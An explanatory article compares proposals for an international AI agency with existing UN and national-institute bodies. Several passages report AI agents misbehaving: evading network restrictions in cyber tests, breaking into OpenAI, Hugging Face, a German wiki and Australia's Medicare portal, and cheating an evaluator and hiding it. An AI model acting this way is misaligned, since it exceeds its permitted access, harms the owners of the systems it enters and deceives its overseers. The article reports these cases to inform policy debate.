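# Proposals for an International Agency for Artificial Intelligence

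## What an international agency is, and which AI bodies already exist

Proposals for an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI) ask states to create a standing organisation that would study AI systems, agree rules for them and, in some versions, check that companies and governments follow the rules. In April 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Anka Reuel called in The Economist for a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI" (IAAI). The legal scholar Simon Chesterman has argued for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency (IAIA), and did so again in 2026 with the computer scientist Wendy Hall. In September 2026, leaders from some twenty countries asked the members of the United Nations (UN) to explore an institution for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. As of December 2026, no agency has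 the powers these proposals describe.

People have used the term "agency" for quite different kinds of international AI body, from a research laboratory to an inspectorate. Most of their proposals borrow from organisations that states have already built in other fields.

### The parts of an intergovernmental organisation

An intergovernmental organisation is a standing body that states create, usually by treaty. It has legal personality, which means it can sign agreements, own property and employ people in its own name. Such organisations usually have a statute, an assembly of all members, a smaller governing board, a secretariat and a budget. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which AI proposals often cite, has all five.

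A statute is an organisation's founding text and sets out its purposes, organs, voting rules and powers. The IAEA's Statute, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, entered into force in July 1957. The agency's assembly, the General Conference, meets every year and gives each member state one vote. The Conference admits new members, approves the budget and elects part of the Board of Governors, which runs the organisation.

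The outgoing Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency designates the ten member states most advanced in atomic technology for seats on the next Board. If any of eight world regions has no state among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. The General Conference elects another 22 members. Leading nuclear states therefore always have seats, but elected members always outnumber designated ones. The founders of an AI agency would probably face a similar bargain.

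The secretariat is the permanent staff. At the IAEA, a Director General heads it for a four-year term under the Board's control. The Statute forbids the staff to seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the Agency. The Board recommends a budget to the General Conference, which either approves it or sends it back with comments. Both bodies need a two-thirds majority to set the amount.

### Lighter forms of cooperation, and four models

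States often settle for much less than this. A treaty can bind them without any staff to run it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but it created no organisation, and each party monitors the others by its own means. A forum for talks, such as the G7 group of large advanced economies, lets leaders meet regularly without a founding treaty or a permanent secretariat. A scientific panel, such as the climate panel described below, assesses evidence and leaves the decisions to governments.

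In a network of national institutes, each government runs and funds its own office, and the offices compare methods. AI has one such network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A standards body writes technical specifications. The best known, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in Geneva, is an association of national standards bodies, and its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

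These forms can overlap. An agency may run a scientific panel or publish standards, and a treaty may assign compliance checks to an existing agency. Four organisations come up repeatedly in the AI proposals.

The IAEA, based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and runs safeguards, a system of declarations, accounting and inspections for nuclear material. Its Statute authorises safeguards over what the Agency itself supplies, and over anything else only when the states concerned request them. Inspecting a member country's whole nuclear industry therefore requires further agreements.

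The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), based in Montreal, is a UN specialised agency, which means a separate organisation tied to the UN by agreement. A 1944 convention established it. Its Council adopts safety standards on matters such as pilot licences and aircraft, and a state that departs from a standard must notify ICAO. National authorities apply the rules to airlines, and ICAO audits those authorities.

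Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. The IPCC assesses published research and does no research of its own. Governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line, which slows the work and gives them a stake in the result.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was founded in 1954. Its member states pool money for accelerators that few of them could afford alone. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. CERN does not regulate anyone, so proposals that cite it as a model are usually for shared research on AI rather than control of it.

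### The UN's bodies for AI

The UN's current arrangements for AI began with an advisory group that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026), Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues credit that report with moving the debate from principles to institutional design. Member states took up both proposals in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*.

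A resolution is a much weaker basis for an agency than a treaty. Both bodies are part of the UN and have no separate legal personality. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. It also limits their work to the non-military domain.

**The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. According to Minkara, their three-year term began on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General proposed the members, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees may not serve. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist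 and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

Most members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are academics, but its *Panel Members* page also lists employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. To guard against bias, the resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members to keep disclosing them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must submit one summary report a year to the General Assembly and may add shorter thematic briefs. Its first, the *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the report also found that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers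 and China about 15%. Any agency would depend heavily on the consent of those two governments.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out in September and dealt with a single incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, got past network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and of those at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The brief relied on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the evaluation group METR, and wider research. This fits the Panel's mandate to synthesise and analyse existing research. The resolution does not entitle the Panel to demand a company's records or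 test a model itself.

The Panel also does not tell governments what to do. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the UN says that the Panel will not set rules or enforce standards. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies in July because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The Panel is freer than the IPCC in one respect. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) notes that the Panel's findings do not go through UN review or approval. Governments may therefore feel less bound by them.

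**The Global Dialogue on AI Governance** is where the Panel presents its annual report. It is open to every UN member state, along with companies, researchers and civil society, and lasts at most two days a year. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page counts delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts total attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers.

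The Dialogue produces a summary by its two co-chairs, who in 2026 were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" they found: AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh it against the risks; the need to close gaps in computing power and skills; the protection of human rights, especially children's; and the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it. Few governments would object to these points, and none of them requires a government to act. The UN describes the Dialogue as "not a regulatory or enforcement body".

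The consultations before the session are more informative because they revealed a disagreement. Tanner and colleagues report that the consultations drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and infrastructure for AI. Most other groups put safety first. An agency built mainly to police frontier models would therefore have to offer many potential members something else as well.

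The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, a somewhat weightier task than their predecessors had. The resolution describes the meeting as annual, but whether both bodies continue will depend on a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

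**The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET)** is the nearest thing the UN has to a secretariat for AI. The General Assembly set it up on 1 January 2025, according to UN ODET's *Who we are*, and it took over from an earlier envoy's office. Led by Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Gill, ODET coordinates digital policy across the UN system and brings governments and companies together. It also runs the Panel's secretariat with staff from two other UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, but does not direct the Panel's scientific work.

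ODET is part of the UN's staff, so it serves the member states and cannot give orders to them or to companies. A UN budget document put the cost of the Global Digital Compact's mandates at $3,290,400 for 2025. That figure is not ODET's whole budget, but it suggests how little states have been willing to pay.

### The network of national institutes

Outside the UN, a group of governments works on the narrower, more technical problem of testing advanced AI models so that results from different countries can be compared. They founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from the name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations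 driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance document. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, and log and debug the tests. It is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models.

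An agency would need something like this work before it could hold a company to any capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers a duty once crossed. But the document is guidance, and the Network has published no rule that binds its members, let alone developers. Its members also have their own interests. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), wrote that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions (CAISI, 2026).

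National governments arrange access to the models themselves. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Tanner and colleagues, the US executive order of June 2026 on frontier models likewise sets up a voluntary framework and expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Membership in the Network does not give an institute in Kenya or Australia the right to examine an American model.

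### The gap

None of these bodies can set a binding standard for AI or send an inspector to check compliance. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed nothing about the events of last summer, no international body could have forced them to. The newer ventures around these bodies lack such powers too. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization is being set up by treaty, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, but Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

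The existing UN bodies could in principle be given more power. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of the Panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker (*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026) that the coming review is the only point at which states could give the two bodies "more teeth", although any state may bring a new resolution to the General Assembly before then. But he was referring to their work on norms and principles. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations to states, so a power to make binding rules or carry out inspections would need a treaty, or at least the consent of each government whose companies would be inspected.

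## The 2023 proposal by Marcus and Reuel, and its forerunners and successors

Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel called for an International Agency for AI (IAAI) on 18 April 2023 in an essay for The Economist, "The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence, say two AI experts". Marcus was an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded and sold an AI company. Reuel was a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier. Two days before the essay appeared, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called on American television for global AI rules.

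Marcus and Reuel complained that governments were writing many rules with little coordination. According to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*, they counted 37 regulations mentioning AI in the past year and noted that Italy had even banned ChatGPT. *AI Experts Call for International Agency to Tackle AI Risks* (Abo Marq, 2023) reports that they objected to this patchwork because it puts everyone's safety at risk and makes companies develop models for different jurisdictions. They also cited a survey in which 91% of 13,000 people in 11 countries agreed that AI needs careful management. The survey is weak support for an international agency, since people who want careful management may want their own government to do it.

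### The call, clause by clause

The proposal is one long sentence, which Marcus later repeated in full in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*. The agency was to be "global" because national rules did not form a coherent whole. Marcus and Reuel did not explain whether every state should join or whether the agency's work should only be useful everywhere. "Neutral" is even vaguer. An agency could be neutral between the United States and China, between rival companies, or between the industry and its critics, and achieving one of these does not guarantee the others.

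Marcus's testimony to the US Senate a month later suggests why he wanted a "non-profit" body. He reminded the senators that OpenAI was founded to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" but had become, in his view, largely beholden to Microsoft. A non-profit agency would not face that financial pressure. But the term leaves the agency's legal form open, since it could describe a small charity in Geneva or a body like the IAEA, which, unlike the charity, can send inspectors into nuclear plants.

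Marcus and Reuel wanted the agency to have "guidance and buy-in" from governments, big technology firms, charities, universities and "society at large". Guidance is advice and buy-in is something like consent, but neither amounts to a vote, a subscription or a legal duty. The sentence lists governments first but gives them no special standing. Reason Foundation's commentary *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* points out that the IAEA is an organisation of governments and "not a collection of stakeholders". It also asks who would represent society at large and who would pick those representatives.

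The agency's purpose was "collaboratively finding governance and technical solutions" for "safe, secure and peaceful" AI, which would have made it closer to a research institute with a policy department than to a regulator. Its scope would have been very wide. According to The Decoder, Marcus and Reuel wanted it to address dangers such as misinformation, election interference and new toxins, as well as privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability. Several later proposals are much narrower and deal only with frontier AI.

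### Three examples

Marcus and Reuel used three examples to show what the IAAI would do. In the first, an employer gives a chatbot a job candidate's entire file and asks for a judgement. The chatbot wasn't built for this, and its answer may be biased. They called such uses "off-label", a term from medicine for prescribing a drug to treat a condition it hasn't been approved for. The agency would have a policy task, deciding how to handle off-label uses, and a technical task, developing tools to audit the systems. The two tasks depend on each other, because a rule against biased hiring advice is hard to enforce without a way to measure bias in a chatbot's answers, and an audit tool has little effect if no employer has to use it.

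In the second example, misinformation, the policy task was to ask how governments might penalise people who spread it on a large scale, and the technical task was to build automated tools to detect and measure it. According to Abo Marq, Marcus and Reuel thought existing technology was better at producing misinformation than at detecting it. Governments would have imposed any penalties, with the agency's experts as advisers, as even Reason Foundation accepted.

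The third example was AutoGPT, an early agent program that used a language model to plan and carry out steps with little human help. Marcus told the Senate that AutoGPT could go online and write code with less human involvement than earlier tools, and warned of security consequences that would be hard to predict. Such programs raise the policy question of what an agent may do without a person's approval, and the technical question of how to stop an agent that exceeds those limits.

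This example has proved the most relevant, given what agents did at OpenAI in mid-2026. But that incident also shows a weakness in the IAAI's division of labour. Outsiders needed OpenAI's records to find out what the agents had done, and neither policy advice nor a new technical tool would have given them the right to see those records.

### Two precedents

Marcus and Reuel offered two precedents. They presented the IAEA as an agency that grew out of the fear of nuclear weapons and has inspection rights, and ICAO as a milder case in which a global agency advises states. They conceded that the risks of AI are very different and still largely unknown, and did not choose between the two models.

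That leaves a large question unanswered, because inspectors need governments to grant them a right of entry, while advisers need only people willing to listen. The governments with the leading AI companies have the most to lose by granting that right. ICAO is also less mild than this contrast implies, since it sets standards and conducts audits.

They also described the IAEA's purpose as the "Promotion of Safe and Peaceful Nuclear Technologies", according to The Decoder. This resembles the way the IAEA describes its work today, but its Statute does not use those words and sets a different objective. Under Article II, as quoted in Chesterman's *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), the Agency is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", while ensuring that its help does not serve a military purpose. Article III includes safety standards among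 the Agency's functions, and Chesterman calls them an incidental role in its early years.

States founded the IAEA primarily to spread nuclear technology, and many joined because they wanted access to it. Marcus and Reuel adopted the IAEA's language of safety and peace but did not offer comparable access to AI, so their proposal gives a country without an AI industry less reason to join.

### What the essay left open

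Marcus and Reuel did not specify whether the IAAI would be based on a treaty or one country's law. They named no members, voting rules or source of funding. They did not say whether the agency could demand information, make binding rules or carry out inspections, and they proposed no consequence for ignoring it. A magazine essay has little room for such details, and they called the agency only "an important start".

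Still, these gaps are connected, so no one can fill them one at a time. If the agency is to inspect as the IAEA does, states have to create it by agreement, and companies are unlikely to be equal members. A foundation or association under national law could more easily admit companies and charities as full members, but it could enter a laboratory only by contract or invitation. The sentence in The Economist allows either arrangement, which made it easy to support but hard to act on.

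### What Marcus and Reuel said later

On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing records that Marcus recommended a new cabinet-level body for AI in the United States and then mentioned the international agency. Senator Dick Durbin replied that an American agency could do nothing about AI from abroad, and asked how anyone could give an international body the authority to regulate fairly.

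"I think that's probably over my pay grade," Marcus answered. He wanted the United States to lead, though the whole world would have to be involved. He also argued that companies might come to support the idea, because models are expensive to train and no company wants to train a separate one for each of some 190 countries.

That argument overstates the cost. A company can often meet local rules without retraining its model, by adding filters or withholding a feature in one market. Common rules would still save companies work, which gives them a reason to want uniform rules, though not necessarily strict ones.

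Altman then said that he wanted to "echo support" for Marcus. He cited the IAEA as a precedent and suggested that the United States could use the supply chain for AI chips, and its power over the companies involved, to set standards that other countries would need to join. This answered Durbin more definitely than Marcus had, but an agency that began this way would have trouble persuading China that it was neutral. Marcus later recalled that Altman had told him of his support before the hearing, but that he had not expected Altman to repeat it to the senators.

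In *Replies to Senate Queries*, dated 13 June, Marcus (2023) answered further questions from the senators and recommended "working towards a global AI agency to coordinate international policy". The same list included stronger measures as separate items. These were a national AI agency, a review of large-scale deployments similar to the US Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, compulsory audits after release, and licences for AI systems. Marcus did not assign any of these to the global agency. Its role was much narrower than in the April proposal in The Economist, which also had the agency developing technical tools.

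By July, Marcus and Reuel were trying an approach that did not have to wait for new laws or an international agreement. With Karen Bakker, a researcher at the University of British Columbia, they launched the Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI. Marcus explained in *Jumpstarting AI Governance* that international agreements can take many years and that large technology companies might skew the rules in their own favour. He also doubted that governments would give scientists and civil society a real say.

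The centre was to offer what its founders called "governance-in-a-box", a package of tools, training and advice for countries without their own expertise, at minimal cost. The philanthropic firm Omidyar Network was its first partner. Marcus reasoned that if enough countries adopted the same procedures, the big companies would have to take them seriously. The plan kept the IAAI's non-profit status and technical work but relied on countries to adopt the package voluntarily. Marcus did not see it as a rival to government action and hoped it might lead to a wider effort.

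Reuel meanwhile co-wrote, with eleven others, a proposal with much stronger enforcement. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or models. A state would be certified if its regulators met agreed minimum standards. Other states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips.

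Trager and colleagues suggested that a state might have to write these trade bans into its own law to gain certification. They reasoned that international enforcement usually fails because each state would rather leave the effort to others, whereas under this rule states would have to act together to avoid enforcing. National regulators would still deal with companies, so a government would not have to show foreign inspectors its industry's secrets. The board would include frontier states, other states, and representatives of the technical community and civil society.

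This proposal fills several of the gaps in the Economist essay by drawing on ICAO, one of the models Trager and colleagues list. It depends on whether countries with large markets will shut out uncertified AI. A ban on American AI products would be very costly for most importers, so the threat of exclusion works best against states that are not leaders in the field. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

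Marcus still supported the original idea shortly before the UK's AI summit of November 2023, when he quoted the IAAI sentence again, welcomed a similar plan from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, and repeated his support for a "CERN for AI". He wanted such bodies to deal with present harms as well as machines that might one day escape human control.

### Whether to begin with a treaty

Other proposals examined legal form in more detail. In 2018 Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, suggested an International Artificial Intelligence Organization. This is separate from the later, similarly named scheme that Reuel worked on. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Erdélyi and Goldsmith argued that the organisation should start informally but be intergovernmental, so that governments would be closely involved and could strengthen it later.

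An informal organisation, such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, relies on shared expectations rather than the binding statute and permanent structures of a formal one. It works through soft law, meaning rules that are imprecise, non-binding, or lack a third party to interpret and enforce them. Erdélyi and Goldsmith compared formal and informal organisations on six points, including loss of national sovereignty, control of information and speed of agreement.

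They saw reasons for a strong organisation, mostly in the long run, because AI may shift the balance of power, which will tempt states to cheat, and cheating will be hard to detect. But they also saw reasons to keep it weak at first, mainly that AI bears on national security, states dislike sharing information about powerful technologies, and nobody could yet predict what the rules would have to cover. They therefore proposed that the organisation be hosted by a neutral country and start with non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards. More binding rules might follow, as they did when the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade grew into the World Trade Organization.

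By 2020, Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought an existing forum might take on the role instead of a new body, and they named the OECD's AI observatory and UNESCO's work on AI ethics among the candidates. Above all, they hoped to reach governments before they settled on conflicting policies. That chance has largely passed, because the European Union, the United States and China now have their own approaches, which an informal organisation would have to reconcile.

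Simon Chesterman made the original case for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency (IAIA) in his book *We, the Robots?* (2021) and set it out more briefly in an article the same year. In the article, he cited Erdélyi and Goldsmith among those who would begin with a less formal organisation. He understood the practical reasons for this but thought it would not be enough, objecting that the modest proposals then on offer had neither "normative teeth" nor the ambition to include every country. He was also unconvinced by the multi-stakeholder model, which the IAAI would later follow. The usual example of that model is ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, and he regarded that as a much narrower technical job than regulating AI.

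Chesterman modelled the IAIA on the IAEA, beginning with the bargain behind it. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed to put all atomic power under one international organisation, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed instead that countries receive nuclear technology for peaceful use if they gave up seeking the bomb. Cosmos' *Redlining the robots* gives Chesterman's short version of the bargain for AI, in which capable countries such as the United States and China agree to share some of their technology around the world.

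In return, states would accept a few red lines. Chesterman proposed to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control" and AI systems that pose a real risk of becoming uncontrollable. He also wanted states to ensure that every AI system can be traced to a legal person who owns, operates or made it. Enforcement would be graduated, and investigators would need the forensic skill to identify who was behind a rogue system. He rejected a worldwide register of AI systems as unworkable, because it might have to include almost every computer program. Safety standards would be an additional task, as they were at the IAEA.

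Some evidence suggests that the bargain would attract members. In the UN's 2026 consultations, governments gave top priority to help with skills and infrastructure. It is harder to see why the leading states would support it. The nuclear powers of the 1950s knew that their monopoly could not last and wanted to slow the spread of the bomb. Chesterman himself doubted that similar conditions held for AI, with both the United States and China wary of outside constraint. He also described a more general problem: "Stricter laws would have fewer adherents; more robust institutions fewer members."

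Five years later, Chesterman accepted a softer start. He and Wendy Hall had both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, and on 6 July 2026, as the UN's Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, they published an essay in The Straits Times. They were responding partly to Altman, who had just proposed a US-led forum on advanced AI without mentioning the UN. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) called for a blueprint for an IAIA, but dropped the earlier comparison with the IAEA and the red lines.

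The new IAIA would maintain a global evidence base. It would support common standards for safety tests, incident reports and monitoring, help governments build up their regulators, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. Chesterman and Hall also suggested that it could host the work of the existing network of national AI institutes, so that poorer countries would benefit too.

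They no longer thought the agency had to start with everyone. "Waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis," they wrote, and they proposed a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil-society groups and responsible companies. They expected countries including Britain, France, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states to build momentum. The United States and China would be indispensable in the long run but should not be able to delay the start. Companies would take part in the discussion but not control it.

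This is close to what Erdélyi and Goldsmith had recommended, except that non-governmental bodies would be among the founders. It is also easier to start than the agency Chesterman proposed in 2021, because nobody has to persuade the American or Chinese government first. However, the coalition would begin without the two countries that have most of the world's AI computing power. It could publish standards for testing frontier models, but it would depend on American and Chinese developers to let anyone apply them.

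### The four designs compared

The table gives each design as its authors first published or later developed it. "Not stated" marks a point that the text does not address.

| Proposal | Legal form | Members | Tasks | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdélyi and Goldsmith's International Artificial Intelligence Organization, 2018, developed by Erdélyi and Goldsmith in 2020 | Intergovernmental organisation, informal at first | Governments, with industry and academia taking part; details left for later | Forum for debate; standards; policy advice | Non-binding recommendations at first; binding rules and enforcement possible later |
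| IAIA, Chesterman, 2021 | Intergovernmental organisation on the model of the IAEA | States, ideally all of them | Red lines; shared benefits of AI; safety standards | Graduated enforcement of the red lines |
| IAAI, Marcus and Reuel, 2023 | "Non-profit"; treaty or national law not stated | Not stated; "guidance and buy-in" from governments, companies, non-profits, academia and the public | Policy and technical solutions, such as audit tools and ways to detect misinformation | Not stated; both the IAEA and ICAO serve as precedents |
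| IAIA, Chesterman and Hall, 2026 | Not stated; need not begin as a universal treaty body | At first a coalition of states, scientific institutions, civil society and companies; votes not stated | Evidence base; common standards; help for regulators; exchange of risk information | No licensing of every model; inspection and enforcement not stated |

Chesterman's 2021 design is the only one that begins with prohibitions, and it also most needs the consent of the strongest states. The work that Chesterman and Hall now propose is less contentious, but other bodies already do parts of it. The UN's panel gathers evidence, the national institutes compare their tests, and the OECD and UNESCO advise governments. To be worth founding, a new agency would have to do these tasks better than the present bodies, or for more countries.

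## Whether the world needs one agency: the argument premise by premise

The case for a single international AI agency rests on five premises:

1. AI causes harms that cross borders.
2. National rules cannot contain those harms.
3. Voluntary commitments by companies are not enough.
4. A standing organisation adds something that treaties, forums and networks do not.
5. One central body does this work better than several would.

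Someone can accept the first four premises and still want several specialised organisations. In 2023, Marcus and Reuel had to argue largely from hypothetical events. Two events in June 2026 now provide a test of their argument. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models worldwide.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It ran without the safeguards usual in public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance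 scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

The portal holds figures on matters such as spending, and OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese objected to the delay as well as the breach. He also complained that OpenAI had given notice by emailing a public mailbox.

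| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for cybersecurity tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
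| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach in its own records and then at least 29 more to write to Australia. Australian officials took the other nine to pass the news on to the prime minister's office.

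In its official inquiry, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the prime minister's department (PM&C) judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and had none suited to a novel incident like this one.

### Do AI harms cross borders?

The Medicare breach crossed a national border, since a company in California ran the agent and the server belonged to the Australian government. Nolan (2026) reported another such case, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI's agents also broke into systems at Hugging Face, the case that the UN's scientific panel examined. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and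 an internal prototype and were working on a benchmark of maximum cyber capability.

The Directorate published that notice on 24 July. Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal five weeks earlier, but the Directorate's cyber security centre did not learn of it until September.

One objection is that most harm from AI stays within one country. If an employer in Lyon uses a biased chatbot to reject applicants from Lyon, French law can deal with it. Online crime crosses borders every day, but states fight it through police cooperation and cybercrime treaties, without a world cyber agency.

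The point about local harm is right, and it counts against the very wide scope of Marcus and Reuel's proposed agency, which would also cover privacy and fairness. The comparison with crime is weaker. Cybercrime treaties help states identify and prosecute offenders who are usually hiding. OpenAI was not hiding, and its researchers had asked for a study of health spending. Australia needed the company's records quickly, and extradition and shared police files do little to help with that. So the premise holds for AI agents that act on the open internet, but whether it holds for other harms depends on the case.

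### Can national rules contain them?

Australia had no law requiring foreign AI developers to report such an incident by a deadline, and PM&C has now advised the government to consider one. A national rule would also have been hard to apply to the agent itself, because OpenAI was using it internally and rules for AI products on sale in Australia might not have covered it.

Yet the breach has made Australia more ambitious about national law. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the government announced plans for the regulator on 10 November. It could impose large penalties on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company that wants Australian customers would have to take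 these penalties seriously even if its laboratory is in San Francisco. If a dozen countries of similar size passed similar laws, they might get most of the benefits expected from an international agency without founding one.

This works less well for small countries. Albanese could raise the breach in person with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenAI apologised publicly within days. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also promised to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. A government whose citizens buy few AI subscriptions can't count on the same treatment. Separate laws would also define an incident in different ways. The European Union's AI Act already requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it defines "serious" by the harm done, and hijacking a wiki may well not qualify.

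The withdrawal of the Anthropic models bears on the same premise from the other side. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company concluded it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the shutdown within hours.

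The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood the worry to be a technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. The company called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). The administration soon relented, and Anthropic planned to start restoring Fable 5 on 1 July and Mythos 5 shortly afterwards (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models*). The usual figure of 18 days is therefore right for Fable 5, counting the full days from 13 to 30 June, but slightly too low for Mythos 5.

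National rules were strong in this case, since one government removed two leading models worldwide in an evening. A more accurate premise is therefore that the few governments that host frontier developers can control them, while the many other governments whose citizens are affected mostly cannot. Businesses in Nairobi and Melbourne lost the models along with those in Ohio, but the Kenyan and Australian governments had no part in the decision.

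This version gives most states a good reason to want an agency, but it gives the United States a much weaker one, because the country would give up some of its freedom to act alone.

An agency probably would not have stopped the June order. States guard their right to make national security decisions, and trade agreements have contained exceptions for them since 1947. But members could agree to warn each other before such an order where possible, or to seek a quick technical opinion on the supposed danger. Other governments had relevant expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. A second opinion might have persuaded Washington that the flaw was minor, or other governments that it was real.

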